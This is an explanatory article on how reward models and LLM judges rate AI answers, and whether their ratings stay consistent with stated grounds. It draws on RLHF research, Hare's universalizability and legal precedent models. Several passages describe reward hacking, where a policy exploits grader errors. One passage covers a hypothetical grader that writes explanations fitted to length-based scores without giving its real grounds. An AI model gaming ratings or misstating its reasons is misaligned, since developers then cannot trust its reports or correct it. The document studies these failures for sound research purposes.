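# Whether AI reward models and graders can be held to consistent value judgments from stated grounds

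## What reward models and graders do, and where their grounds come from

A reward model is a learned model that rates the answers of another AI system, usually a large language model, so that developers can train that system to earn higher ratings. Developers use reward models for tasks that no simple program can check. A program can verify a sum or run code against tests, but it can't check whether a reply to a worried patient is accurate, complete and calm. People can judge that, but far too slowly and expensively for the number of answers that training involves. Some developers train the reward model on human judgments. Others instruct an existing language model, called an LLM judge, to rate or compare answers.

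Reward models and LLM judges are both graders. They take a question and one or more answers, and return a verdict. The model that learns from the verdicts is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of worked examples. The policy learns to do more of whatever the grader rates highly, so the basis for the ratings matters. The considerations that ought to decide a rating are its grounds. Graders have different grounds, and some have none that anyone could read.

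### Four kinds of grader

The oldest kind in common use turns an answer into a single number. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip they preferred. The researchers then fitted a model that gives each clip a number, such that the numbers predict the choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives it in its logistic form. For two answers A and B with ratings $r_A$ and $r_B$:

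$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(r_B - r_A)}$$

Suppose the model rates A at 2 and B at 1. The formula then gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, that a person will prefer A. A gap of three points would give 95%, and equal ratings give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, which uses the difference between two players' points to estimate who will win. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty.

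The formula uses only the difference between ratings. Ratings of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as ratings of 2 and 1, so a single rating has no meaning on its own.

The method carries over to text with little change. For OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The researchers took a language model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into words, and trained the rest to output one number. The result, a scalar reward model, can rate any answer to any prompt but cannot write an explanation of its rating.

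Reward models have to be trained on noisy human choices. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, each contractor would have picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 1.6. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random in 10% of cases, which keeps every prediction between 5% and 95% however large the gap. They counted a declared tie as half a vote for each clip and left out pairs that a person could not compare. A scalar reward model therefore learns nothing from pairs that people could not compare, although it still scores each answer in such a pair.

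An LLM judge reads a prompt containing a question, one or two answers, and instructions in ordinary language, then writes a verdict. Developers can change its standards by changing the prompt, whereas a scalar reward model would need new comparisons. A generative reward model is trained to rate answers, like a scalar reward model, but it can still write, like an LLM judge, and it produces an explanation before or with its verdict. According to *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), such models usually earn a training reward of 1 if their verdict matches the human label and 0 if it does not. The quality of the explanation does not affect this reward.

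The rubric grader splits the job into pieces. Take a user who writes to a chatbot that he has chest pain and asks what is going on. A developer might attach this rubric to the question:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Urges an emergency call | +5 |
| Asks about symptoms | +2 |
| Explains possible causes | +2 |
| Asserts a certain diagnosis | −4 |

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a grader usually applies such a list. For each criterion, an LLM judge separately receives the conversation and that criterion, writes a short explanation, and then answers true or false. Simple code then computes the rating as a weighted sum of the verdicts.

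The judge's prompt has to spell out some rules that a human examiner would apply without thinking. A criterion with several parts counts as met only if the answer meets all of them, but an answer need not cover every example that follows the words "such as". Criteria with negative points cause more trouble, because the judge must report whether the bad thing is present, not whether the answer is good. For the last line of the chest-pain rubric, "true" means that the answer claimed to know the diagnosis, so the answer loses four points. Zhang and colleagues' prompt includes two worked examples of this.

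Some developers ask the grader for a score from 0 to 10 on each criterion instead of true or false, and some send the whole rubric in one call to save money. Others ask for the verdict first and the explanation second. Because a language model generates text in order, an explanation that comes after the verdict cannot have influenced it.

### How ratings become training

A rating alone isn't enough to guide training, because an answer rated 0.6 might be the policy's best on a hard question or its worst on an easy one. PPO, the older method, trains a further model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected rating. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs less compute. The policy writes several answers to the same question, the grader rates each one, and the group's average serves as the expected rating. For a group of $G$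 answers with ratings $r_1, \dots, r_G$, answer $i$ receives the "advantage"

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. Training then makes the text of an answer with a positive advantage more probable and the text of one with a negative advantage less probable. Four answers rated 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.28, so the first moves up with an advantage of 1.41, the last moves down with −1.41, and the middle two stay where they are. The *DeepSeekMath* researchers sampled 64 answers per question; Zhang and colleagues sampled eight.

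The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt. A grader therefore does harm when it treats those answers differently for no good reason, but scoring them all too generously by the same amount is harmless because the average rises equally.

The signal fails most simply when every answer in a group earns the same rating, because every advantage is then zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. Rubrics with only a few true-or-false criteria produce ties easily because few totals are possible. In Zhang and colleagues' default setup, 26% to 38% of answer pairs tied, depending on the models and the subject, and all the answers tied in 3% to 8% of groups. With a small judge that read the whole rubric at once, the share of fully tied groups reached 34% in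 one setting. Grading answers only as right or wrong can produce even more tied groups. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a study of mathematical problem-solving, 60.7% of groups contained only correct or only incorrect answers.

One remedy is to discard such groups and sample more. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that its score on a competition mathematics exam rose from 42% to 50% when the researchers added this step to their other changes. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains models to assess image quality, found that 15.75% of its groups had no spread in ratings. Resampling improved results slightly but made each pass through the data about 40% slower, and the researchers went back to plain GRPO.

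A grader's random errors have the most effect when the answers in a group are about equally good. Suppose eight answers to the chest-pain question are equally good, but the grader misjudges a single criterion in one of them, so seven ratings agree and one is lower. The formula gives the lower-rated answer an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38. These figures are the same whether the error lowered the rating by half or by a thousandth, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales any spread to the same size. In a group of $G$ answers where all but one tie, the lower-rated answer always gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{G-1}$.

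Such errors are not rare. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several graders with the majority vote of three much stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap grader, credited answers with meeting a criterion that the panel judged unmet in about 10% of medical verdicts and 20% of scientific ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model, the figure was around 5% in both. Because the panel also consists of language models, these figures measure disagreement with better graders, not errors against a known truth. Some of the disagreements are systematic, and a policy can learn to exploit a grader's systematic errors. This can lead to reward hacking, where a policy earns high ratings in ways that don't serve what the ratings were meant to measure.

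A finer scale does not solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues replaced true-or-false verdicts with scores from 0 to 10, ties between answers became less common in all eight of their settings, and the trained policies did better in 10 of 16 comparisons. But with the stronger of their two judges, the scores were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts in all four settings. Presumably, some of the tied answers should have stayed tied.

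### How written criteria entered training

Human raters had written standards from the beginning. The contractors who compared video clips in 2017 had a sentence or two describing each task, and OpenAI's contractors in 2022 had detailed instructions. The reward models trained on their ratings were not given these texts.

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, a language model read two answers to a prompt along with a principle from a short written list, the "constitution", and chose the answer that fitted the principle better. Anthropic then trained a reward model on those choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness. The principles shaped the reward model's training data but were not part of its input when it rated answers.

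OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards method, from 2024, applied the criteria while rating each answer. The developers broke their rules for handling unsafe requests into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as whether it contains an apology or passes judgment on the user. A language model checked the statements, and the method added a weighted sum of the results to an ordinary reward model's rating. The developers used the same small set of statements for many prompts.

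Rubrics written for individual questions became prominent in 2025. For each of the 5,000 conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical answers, physicians wrote criteria worth positive or negative points. The chest-pain rubric above is of this type. Rubrics as Rewards, by Gunjal and colleagues, uses such criteria for training rather than testing. A judge checks a policy's medical and scientific answers against the criteria, and GRPO uses the verdicts to update the policy.

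In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues described rubric-based judging as widely adopted for open-ended questions and cited more than a dozen papers from 2025 and 2026 that train on it or study it. Those citations are evidence about research, and Zhang and colleagues don't estimate the share of commercial training runs that use rubrics. They also complain that this literature mostly examines whether the trained policy improved and seldom whether the verdicts were right.

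For Mahmoud and colleagues, the appeal of rubrics is control. A rubric spells out "quality" as a set of goals that a person can read, while a single overall rating leaves it implicit. At the scale of training, machines often write the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts, each with its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated criteria. ResearchQA, a test of scholarly answers across 75 fields, draws its criteria from published survey articles. A criterion may thus come from a physician's considered view, a sentence in a review paper or a language model's guess at what a good answer contains, and the grader applies them all in the same way.

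### Three things called grounds

People may mean any of three things when they say a grader rates an answer "on the ground that" it urges an emergency call.

They may mean that the grader had a criterion to that effect before it saw the answer. Rubrics, constitutions and a company's content rules are all criteria of this kind. They may mean that the grader gave it as a reason in its critique, the written explanation of its verdict. Or they may mean that the advice to call an ambulance actually affected the rating, so that the same answer without it would have scored lower. This last kind of ground is a fact about how the grader behaves, so it can't be established just by reading the criteria or the critique. It may involve features that neither mentions, such as the answer's length or confident tone.

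| Grader | Criteria given in advance | Reasons written | Features that move the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | None | None | Always |
| LLM judge | Whatever the prompt contains | If the prompt asks for them | Always |
| Generative reward model | Sometimes | Yes | Always |
| Rubric grader | Yes, item by item | Usually, for each criterion | Always |

A scalar reward model has no stated criteria, only features of an answer that raise or lower its score. It learns from the choices of labelers who follow written instructions, but its connection to those instructions can be loose. In OpenAI's 2022 project, labelers were told to put helpfulness to the user first when comparing answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models. The reward model received neither instruction and was trained on which answers labelers preferred under the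 first. A developer can test whether such a model's ratings match the labelers' guidelines, but the model does not use those guidelines to produce its ratings.

Two graders can reach the same verdict for different reasons, and a developer who looks only at verdicts will not see the difference. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. One response exceeded the limit and never named the product. The other kept its advertisements short and included a heading saying they were under 100 characters. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both preferred the second response, as did the human experts. o3 noted that the first response had exceeded the limit and left out the name, and its reasons matched three of the experts' four. The smaller o3-mini cited the second response's heading, emoji and clear layout, and matched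 none of the experts' reasons.

Even that comparison is between two pieces of writing. It shows that o3-mini's stated reasons were poor although its choice was sound. It doesn't show whether the heading and the emoji determined the choice, or whether something else did and o3-mini produced reasons that were easy to generate.

The same gap can exist in the chest-pain case without being visible in the grader's output. A grader with the criterion "urges an emergency call" reads an answer that opens with that advice, marks the criterion true, and explains that the answer puts emergency help first. The criterion, reason and verdict are consistent. But if the grader would also have marked the criterion true for an answer that sounded urgent and never mentioned an ambulance, then the urgent tone was driving the verdict. The policy would learn to produce that tone, because it learns from the ratings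 and not from the rubric or the critique.

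## What it takes for a rating to be consistent with its grounds

A written explanation seems to give developers a way to check a grader. If the grader passes one answer because it urges an emergency call, it should also pass a similar answer that urges one. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong, and a developer can see that without knowing any medicine. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

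1. A judge who reaches a verdict because of certain grounds must reach the same verdict wherever those grounds hold and nothing else relevant differs.
2. The grader has stated its grounds.
3. Developers can therefore check its other verdicts against those grounds.

Both premises need qualifying, and the qualifications determine how much such a check can show.

### Why one verdict commits a judge to others

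The idea that one verdict commits a judge to others comes from the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, who called it universalizability. According to Lemasters's *Hare on Universalizability*, Hare held that a moral judgment "logically commits the speaker to making a similar judgement about anything" that is exactly like the original subject, or like it in the relevant respects. Hare thought that someone who calls one act right and another wrong must identify a difference between them, or at least admit that there is one, to be making moral judgments at all.

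This rests on what philosophers call supervenience, the claim that two things can't differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* uses the example of a bank manager who wrongly embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible for a second act to be right if it matches the first in how much he stole, how he did it, what he spent it on and everything that followed. By the same reasoning, one answer to a worried patient can't be better than another unless the answers differ in some way that makes it better.

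Supervenience in this form concerns acts and answers, but the philosopher James Klagge proposed a version about judgments, which fits graders more closely. In his version, anyone who treats two cases as ethically different while believing them identical in every underlying respect makes a mistake. Philosophers disagree about the kind of mistake, which might be a false belief, an unjustified one, a misuse of words or a moral failing. For graders, it is enough to consider whether the verdicts are false. If a grader passes one answer and fails another that is the same in every relevant respect, at least one of the verdicts is false. A developer can know this without knowing which one, and without deciding whether a language model can commit itself to anything.

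Universalizability also covers plain descriptions. In *Freedom and reason*, Hare (1963) argued that describing one thing in a certain way commits us to the same description of anything relevantly similar. This matters for rubrics because many of their criteria are descriptive, such as "urges an emergency call", rather than evaluative, such as "is a good answer". Hare's argument applies to both kinds, but he thought the rules linking description to moral judgment were substantive, not just rules about what words mean. Two graders that disagree about whether an answer urges a call have probably read the answer or the criterion differently, while two that disagree about whether the call makes the answer good have different standards.

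Alasdair MacIntyre disputed that all moral judgments are universalizable. He borrowed an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a French student during the Second World War has to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. The student might conclude that he ought to go, without thinking that anyone else in his position ought to do the same. MacIntyre believed that Hare had mistaken one kind of morality, the liberal requirement that the same standard apply to everyone, for the logic of all morality. He may have been right about people who are choosing how to live, but a grader's job is to apply the same standard to many answers, so its developers want it to meet the liberal requirement.

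Don Locke's objection is harder to dismiss. He complained that Hare's thesis amounts to saying that cases are alike unless they are different. Any two answers differ in something, even if only a comma, so if every difference can count as relevant, no two verdicts can ever be inconsistent. Supervenience has the same problem, because the claim that a thing's value depends on *all* its properties is true but empty. A grader that scored answers by counting their commas would satisfy it, since two answers with the same text always have the same number of commas.

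Stated grounds solve this problem because they limit which differences count. The claim that a verdict depends on whether the answer urges an emergency call rules out a great deal, while the claim that it depends on the text rules out almost nothing. A developer can also check whether the more specific claim is true. The grounds needn't be broad to do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that Hare distinguished universal principles from general ones. "Always give true evidence on oath" covers far fewer cases than "Always tell the truth", but both are universal because neither mentions a particular person. Likewise, a rubric for a single medical question is universal if it applies in the same way to every answer to that question.

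### Grounds that leave something out

But a grader rarely states all of its grounds. Suppose it passes an answer to the chest-pain question and explains that the answer urges an emergency call. It then fails another answer that also urges a call but adds that the user could save time by driving himself to the hospital. Taken literally, the stated ground required a pass, but few people would call the grader inconsistent. They would say its explanation left out a condition that nobody had needed to mention before.

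People's principles are incomplete in the same way. In *The Language of Morals*, Hare (1952) describes a learner driver who has been taught always to signal before stopping. When a child runs into the road, the driver keeps both hands on the wheel and stops without signaling. From then on, the driver accepts the rule with an exception for emergencies. Hare wrote that "we are always setting precedents for ourselves," and he saw this as a decision about the principle itself rather than a departure from it.

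If a grader can add an exception whenever a verdict doesn't fit its stated grounds, no verdict can ever show that the grader is inconsistent. Courts face the same problem because later judges often modify the rules that earlier judges laid down. The legal theorists A. W. B. Simpson and Joseph Raz proposed that a later court may only narrow a rule, and that the narrowed rule must still support every decision that courts have already based on the original rule.

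The same limits apply to graders. A grader can narrow its original ground to "urges an emergency call and doesn't tell the user to drive", which still supports the first pass. It can't narrow the ground to "urges an emergency call in the opening sentence" if the answer that passed put that advice at the end. An exception also applies to later verdicts. If the grader fails one answer for telling the user to drive, it can't pass a later one that does the same unless it can point to a further difference.

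### Reasons that lose and reasons that change sides

Even a full list of grounds may not determine a verdict, because the grounds can conflict. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher writing in the 1930s, thought people have several basic duties, which he called "prima facie", and that any of them can give way to another. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend should break the appointment to help the victims of an accident. The promise still counts, but the need for help outweighs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes Ross as accepting general principles about what counts, but not about what a person should do overall.

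A grader might state honesty and gentleness as its grounds for rating answers to a patient with advanced cancer who asks what her scan means. One answer opens with survival figures, and another is kind but offers the figures only if she wants them. The grader prefers the first. A second patient asks the same question but says that she is alone tonight and frightened, and the grader prefers the gentler answer. Both verdicts may be right, and both rest on the same two grounds, but those grounds don't specify how frightened a patient must be before gentleness should take priority.

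If a developer gives each ground a number of points, as rubrics do, the points that suit the first patient may be wrong for the second. Ross doubted that any formula could settle every such conflict. Some philosophers who share his view see this as an advantage. Berker's *Particular Reasons* describes their hope that several basic principles will cover all of morality and still leave a permanent role for judgment in particular cases.

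A stated reason that other reasons can outweigh must still count whenever it applies, which is a weaker commitment. If someone rewrites the blunt answer in kinder words without changing what it reveals, a grader whose stated grounds include gentleness shouldn't rate it lower. And if two answers differ only in gentleness, the gentler one should get the higher rating.

Jonathan Dancy, a contemporary British philosopher, denies even this. In *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, Levine illustrates the assumption Dancy rejects with a complicated case of adultery. People may not know what to think of the case overall, but they believe they know whether deceit, pleasure and love each count for or against it. Dancy argues that a consideration can count in favor of an act in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. In one of his examples, a person borrows a book and then learns that the lender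 stole it from a library. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but Dancy says it is no reason at all in this case.

Graders encounter reversals of this kind. When a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a small child with a fever, stating the exact dose makes the answer better. An exact figure makes the answer worse if a user says that he wants to harm himself and asks about quantities of the same drug. In that case, precision is part of what is wrong with the answer, not a merit that something else outweighs.

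*Ethics without reasons?*, a discussion of Dancy's 2004 book *Ethics Without Principles*, replies that his examples involve reasons that aren't ultimate. On this view, the dose mattered only because it helped the parent keep a child safe, and safety counts in the same direction in both conversations. The paper adds that it is hard to see how some principles could ever change direction, such as the principle that causing an animal to suffer counts against an act.

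The reply is plausible, but following it would make grading harder. A judge can check fairly reliably whether an answer states a dose, but two careful readers may disagree about whether the answer keeps the user safe. Rubric writers choose specific criteria because graders can check them, and these are the criteria most likely to count for an answer in one case and against it in another.

They can also add conditions, so that a criterion rewards an exact dose unless the user has expressed a wish to self-harm. This criterion is narrow but still universal in Hare's sense. Particularists like Dancy expect such lists of conditions never to end. Berker says they deny that any number of basic principles, even 207, would be enough.

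This problem is smaller in training, because GRPO compares only answers to the same question. Giving an exact dose counts in favor of any answer in the parent's group and against any answer in the other group. A rubric written for one question therefore doesn't need to account for many of the reversals that would cause problems for a fixed list applied to thousands of questions. It still has to account for some, because each answer also supplies some context. The same joke may comfort the reader in a warm answer and hurt them in a dismissive one.

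### A weaker constraint, taken from precedent

Courts often face incomplete rules and conflicting reasons, but earlier decisions still constrain them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares this practice with efforts to align AI systems with human values. A judge looks for patterns in past cases, decides the new one and gives reasons that inform later judges. In the paper's analogy, precedent guides a court as training data guides an AI system.

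The philosopher John Horty's reason model is a formal account of what precedent requires. In this model, an earlier decision shows which reasons the court considered more important than others, rather than setting a rule for later courts to follow. Later courts must not contradict that ranking.

To apply the model to a grader, suppose that it passes or fails answers to the chest-pain question. Its developers have listed in advance which features count toward passing and which count toward failing. For each verdict, the grader names one or more features of the answer as its reason. Let $X$ be all the listed features that the answer has, and let $R$ be the stated reason. Take any set $W$ of features that count against the verdict and any set $Z$ of features that count for it. The verdict then ranks $W$ below $Z$ under these conditions:

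$$W < Z \quad \text{if} \quad W \subseteq X \ \text{ and } \ R \subseteq Z$$

Whatever in the answer counted against the verdict ranks below the stated reason and below any larger set of favorable features that includes that reason. A group of verdicts is inconsistent if, for some $W$ and $Z$, it ranks $W$ below $Z$ and also $Z$ below $W$.

Here are three short cases:

| Answer | Features for passing | Features for failing | Verdict and stated reason |
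|---|---|---|---|
| A | Urges an emergency call; explains possible causes | Asserts a certain diagnosis | Pass, because it urges the call |
| B | Urges an emergency call | Asserts a certain diagnosis; recommends leftover prescription tablets | Fail, because of the tablets |
| C | Urges an emergency call; asks about symptoms | Asserts a certain diagnosis | Fail, because of the diagnosis |

The verdict on A ranks the emergency call above the diagnosis, and the verdict on B ranks the tablets above the emergency call. These verdicts are consistent, since the tablets can matter most, then the call, then the diagnosis. The verdict on C ranks the diagnosis above everything in C's favor, including the emergency call, so it contradicts the verdict on A. Having passed A for the reason it gave, the grader must also pass C, because the diagnosis is the only thing against C.

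*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes two alternatives to the reason model. Under the strict model, a precedent binds whenever its reason applies to the new case. The grader would therefore have to pass B despite the tablets, because B also urges an emergency call. The result model, also Horty's, is based only on features and outcomes, not stated reasons. It requires the grader to repeat an earlier verdict only if every difference makes the new case at least as strong for that outcome. The grader wouldn't have to pass C, because C lacks A's explanation of possible causes, which is one of A's merits.

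If the grader had given no reason for passing A, it could have failed C without contradiction. The reason it gave rules this out, but a reason that included more might not. If the grader had said that A passed because it urged the call *and* explained the causes, it could still have failed C consistently. A critique that lists every merit of an answer therefore commits the grader to less than one that names only the decisive merit.

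The reason model accommodates Ross's point well, because a reason can be outweighed in one answer and still prevail in another. Dancy's point is harder to accommodate, because the model as set out here fixes in advance which side each feature favors. "States an exact dose" would have to be split into two features, one for each kind of conversation. The list of features must also be fixed. If the grader can add new ones as it goes along, it can distinguish any answer from any other, and Locke's objection applies again.

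Real graders' records will also contain contradictions, which make them a poor guide to new cases. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* gives an example in which a court decides one case for the plaintiff, then finds for the defendant in a case where the plaintiff's position is stronger. Under the result model, the first precedent requires a third case to go to the plaintiff and the second requires it to go to the defendant. In a court, the order of the decisions helps settle which precedent to follow. A grader that rates several answers in parallel has no such order, so a developer can tell that two verdicts conflict but not which one to correct.

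### Five separate demands

All of this assumes that the stated grounds produced the verdict, which the opening argument needs but doesn't establish. A verdict commits a judge to similar verdicts when the judge reached it *because of* the grounds, but the second premise is only that the grader has *stated* some grounds. If later verdicts conflict with those grounds, a developer has found a fault in either the verdicts or the explanation. If they agree, the stated grounds may have decided the verdicts or may only happen to fit them.

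"Consistent with its grounds" can thus mean several things, and it helps to separate five demands:

- Repeatability: the grader gives the same verdict when it grades the same input again.
- Derivation: the verdict follows from the stated grounds, so that someone who had only those grounds, and accepted them, would arrive at it.
- Dependence: the verdict changes when the answer changes on a stated ground that should make a difference, and stays the same when only other things change.
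- Completeness: the grounds leave out nothing that ought to affect the verdict, including exceptions and ways of settling conflicts.
- Truth: the answer really has the features that the grounds mention, and those features really make it better or worse in the way the grader claims.

A grader's explanations can be accurate and fit its scores even when the scores were produced another way. An imaginary grader counts the words in an answer and converts the count into a score out of ten. It then prompts a language model to write an explanation that fits the score without mentioning length. A 300-word answer about chest pain gets a nine, with the explanation that it includes advice to call emergency services, questions about symptoms and a discussion of possible causes. A 50-word answer with only the advice to call gets a three, with the explanation that it lacks the questions and the discussion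 of causes. Both explanations are accurate.

The scores are repeatable because the same text always has the same word count. They also meet the requirement for derivation if the language model is good at its task. A reader who saw only the explanations would find the scores reasonable and might guess that the grader had a sensible rubric.

The score does not depend on the stated grounds at all. Adding 250 words of repetition to the short answer raises its score to nine, although nothing relevant has improved. Replacing the long answer's advice about the emergency call with the same number of words about diet leaves its score at nine, and the language model writes a different explanation. Changing one feature at a time reveals this failure, which reading the explanations could not. Experiments are needed to find out whether real graders ever write their explanations after the score is set,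 as this one does.

This grader's explanations are complete and true only by luck. Long answers often contain more of what a patient needs, and then the explanation can be both complete and accurate. When a long answer is bad, the language model has to leave out the faults, make something up or treat a trivial merit as decisive. The reason model would catch some of these cases if the list of features were fixed, because two answers with the same features but different lengths would eventually get opposite verdicts. But if the language model could see its earlier explanations and add new features freely, it could indefinitely avoid contradicting itself.

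If the same grader stated its real grounds, it would explain every score by saying that longer answers are better and giving the answer's word count. It would still give an answer the same score every time, but the score would now follow from the stated grounds and change only when the length changes. The grader would fully meet the demands for repeatability, derivation and dependence, yet it would be useless for judging medical advice. More words don't make an answer better, and its grounds leave out everything that matters to the patient. A policy trained on its ratings would learn to pad its answers.

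Hare insisted that universalizability is a logical thesis from which nothing morally substantial follows. It rules out combinations of judgments, not individual ones. For example, one grader might hold that shorter answers are always better, and another might disagree. Each could pass every check against its own stated grounds, even though they can't both be right.

Hare hoped that consistency, combined with people's own wishes, would put pressure on their values. In his best-known example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to put debtors in prison. If B says he ought to have A imprisoned, he has to accept that C ought to have him imprisoned too. Most people in B's position would withdraw the judgment, but Hare admitted that a "fanatic" might not. Someone devoted enough to the principle that debtors belong in prison could consistently accept going there himself.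 Hare later tried to solve this problem by arguing that moral judgment requires giving equal weight to everyone's preferences, but that argument met with considerable skepticism.

B changes his mind because he doesn't want to go to prison, but a grader faces no comparable consequence when its standard applies to every answer, so it is in the fanatic's position from the start. To find out that length is a bad ground, a developer needs evidence from outside the grader, such as what physicians think of the answers or what happens to patients who follow them.

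## Whether the same answer gets the same rating twice

A developer can check repeatability without outside evidence by running the grader again on the same answer with the same criteria. The developer can also change details unrelated to the answer's quality, such as which of two answers comes first, whether the top score is 5 or 1, or how the instructions are worded. None of these changes alters the grounds, so a grader that rates answers on its stated grounds should return the same verdict every time. Most LLM judges don't return the same verdict every time, although how often they fail depends heavily on what they are grading.

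### Running the grader again

A language model writes by choosing each word from a list of candidates, each with its own probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable word. At temperature 1, it draws words in proportion to their probabilities, so a judge that gives "A is better" a probability of 70% and "B is better" 30% will pick B in about three runs out of ten. A scalar reward model returns the same number for the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences, because it doesn't draw words at random.

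Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. There were 29 questions, on subjects from coding to ethics. The flip rate for a question is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{50}$$

If 40 verdicts favor A and 10 favor B, the flip rate is 20%. Two runs picked at random will disagree more often, about 32% of the time, because either run can be the one that favors B.

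The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but few questions were close to the mean. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while eight of the 29 questions exceeded 20% for each judge. One reached 56%; rates can exceed 50% because a tie is a third outcome. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good, so pairs with a clear winner would probably have lower rates. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, so the mean includes order effects as well as chance.

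Taking a majority vote over several runs gives more consistent verdicts than relying on a single run. Yagubyan calculated how often a smaller number of runs would reproduce the majority verdict of all 50. A single run did so 86.6% of the time. It took three runs to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. For the 15 least stable questions, though, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 didn't reach 95%.

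Majority voting over repeated runs is least reliable on the pairs where the judge's verdict varies most. If a judge picks A in 90% of runs, a vote over three independent runs will pick A 97% of the time. If it picks A in 55% of runs, a vote over 11 independent runs will still pick B more than a third of the time. Voting also converges on the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

Setting the temperature to 0 costs less than voting. It reduced the mean flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, which still changed its verdict on seven of the 29 questions. Yagubyan thinks the remaining changes come from how the provider batches requests. Temperature 0 also hides close calls. A judge that leans toward A by 51% to 49% will choose A every time, so the developer can't see that the pair was almost a tie.

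Scores for single answers vary between runs too. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges score answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times each at temperature 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their most common score in 70% to 80% of runs, and the least consistent in 40% to 50%. Because most scores fell near the top of the scale, a one-point change could easily reverse the order of two answers.

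Girrbach and colleagues propose averaging all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, instead of sampling a single score. If a judge gives 7 a probability of 30%, 8 a probability of 60% and 9 a probability of 10%, the answer's rating is 7.8. The same input then always gets the same rating, ties become rare, and average accuracy on comparisons rose by up to five percentage points. But the method takes the probabilities immediately after the prompt, before the judge can write a critique, so developers who use it to make ratings repeatable can't base those ratings on written reasons.

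### Swapping the two answers

A judge comparing two answers should prefer the same one whichever it reads first. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tried both orders on 1,120 pairs. Llama3-8B, a small model, gave incompatible verdicts on 76.2% of them, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25.3%. The test doesn't separate the effect of order from chance, so some of these verdicts would have changed in a repeat run with the same order.

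Larger judges are more consistent, but less so when the answers are similar. Feng and colleagues collected six answers to each of 650 questions in two ways. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six came from Gemini-2.5-Flash. Judges were about 200% more inconsistent on the hard version, where even the best, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, failed to keep a stable preference in nearly a quarter of cases. The hard version resembles training with GRPO, in which a single policy writes every answer in a group. A judge that is consistent when it ranks strong models against weak ones may therefore be much less consistent when it supplies rewards for training.

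Human judges were also inconsistent, giving incompatible verdicts on about a third of pairs in complex tasks, so a perfectly repeatable grader would be more consistent than the people it learned from.

Feng and colleagues suspect that a judge without a fixed standard for a question picks different grounds for each pair of answers, which they call situational preference. If they are right, a judge should be more consistent when it has to settle on its grounds in advance. When judges wrote their own rubric for a question before comparing the answers, incompatible verdicts fell by 16.1%, though most of the inconsistency remained.

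The usual precaution is to run every comparison in both orders, which doubles the computation. Some developers then average the two results, and others declare a tie whenever the results conflict. Declaring ties creates another problem, which appears in the next tests.

### Preferences that go in circles

Suppose a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking or set of Bradley–Terry ratings fits those verdicts, because A would have to be rated higher than itself. A scalar reward model trained on these three verdicts alone would fit them best by giving all three answers the same rating.

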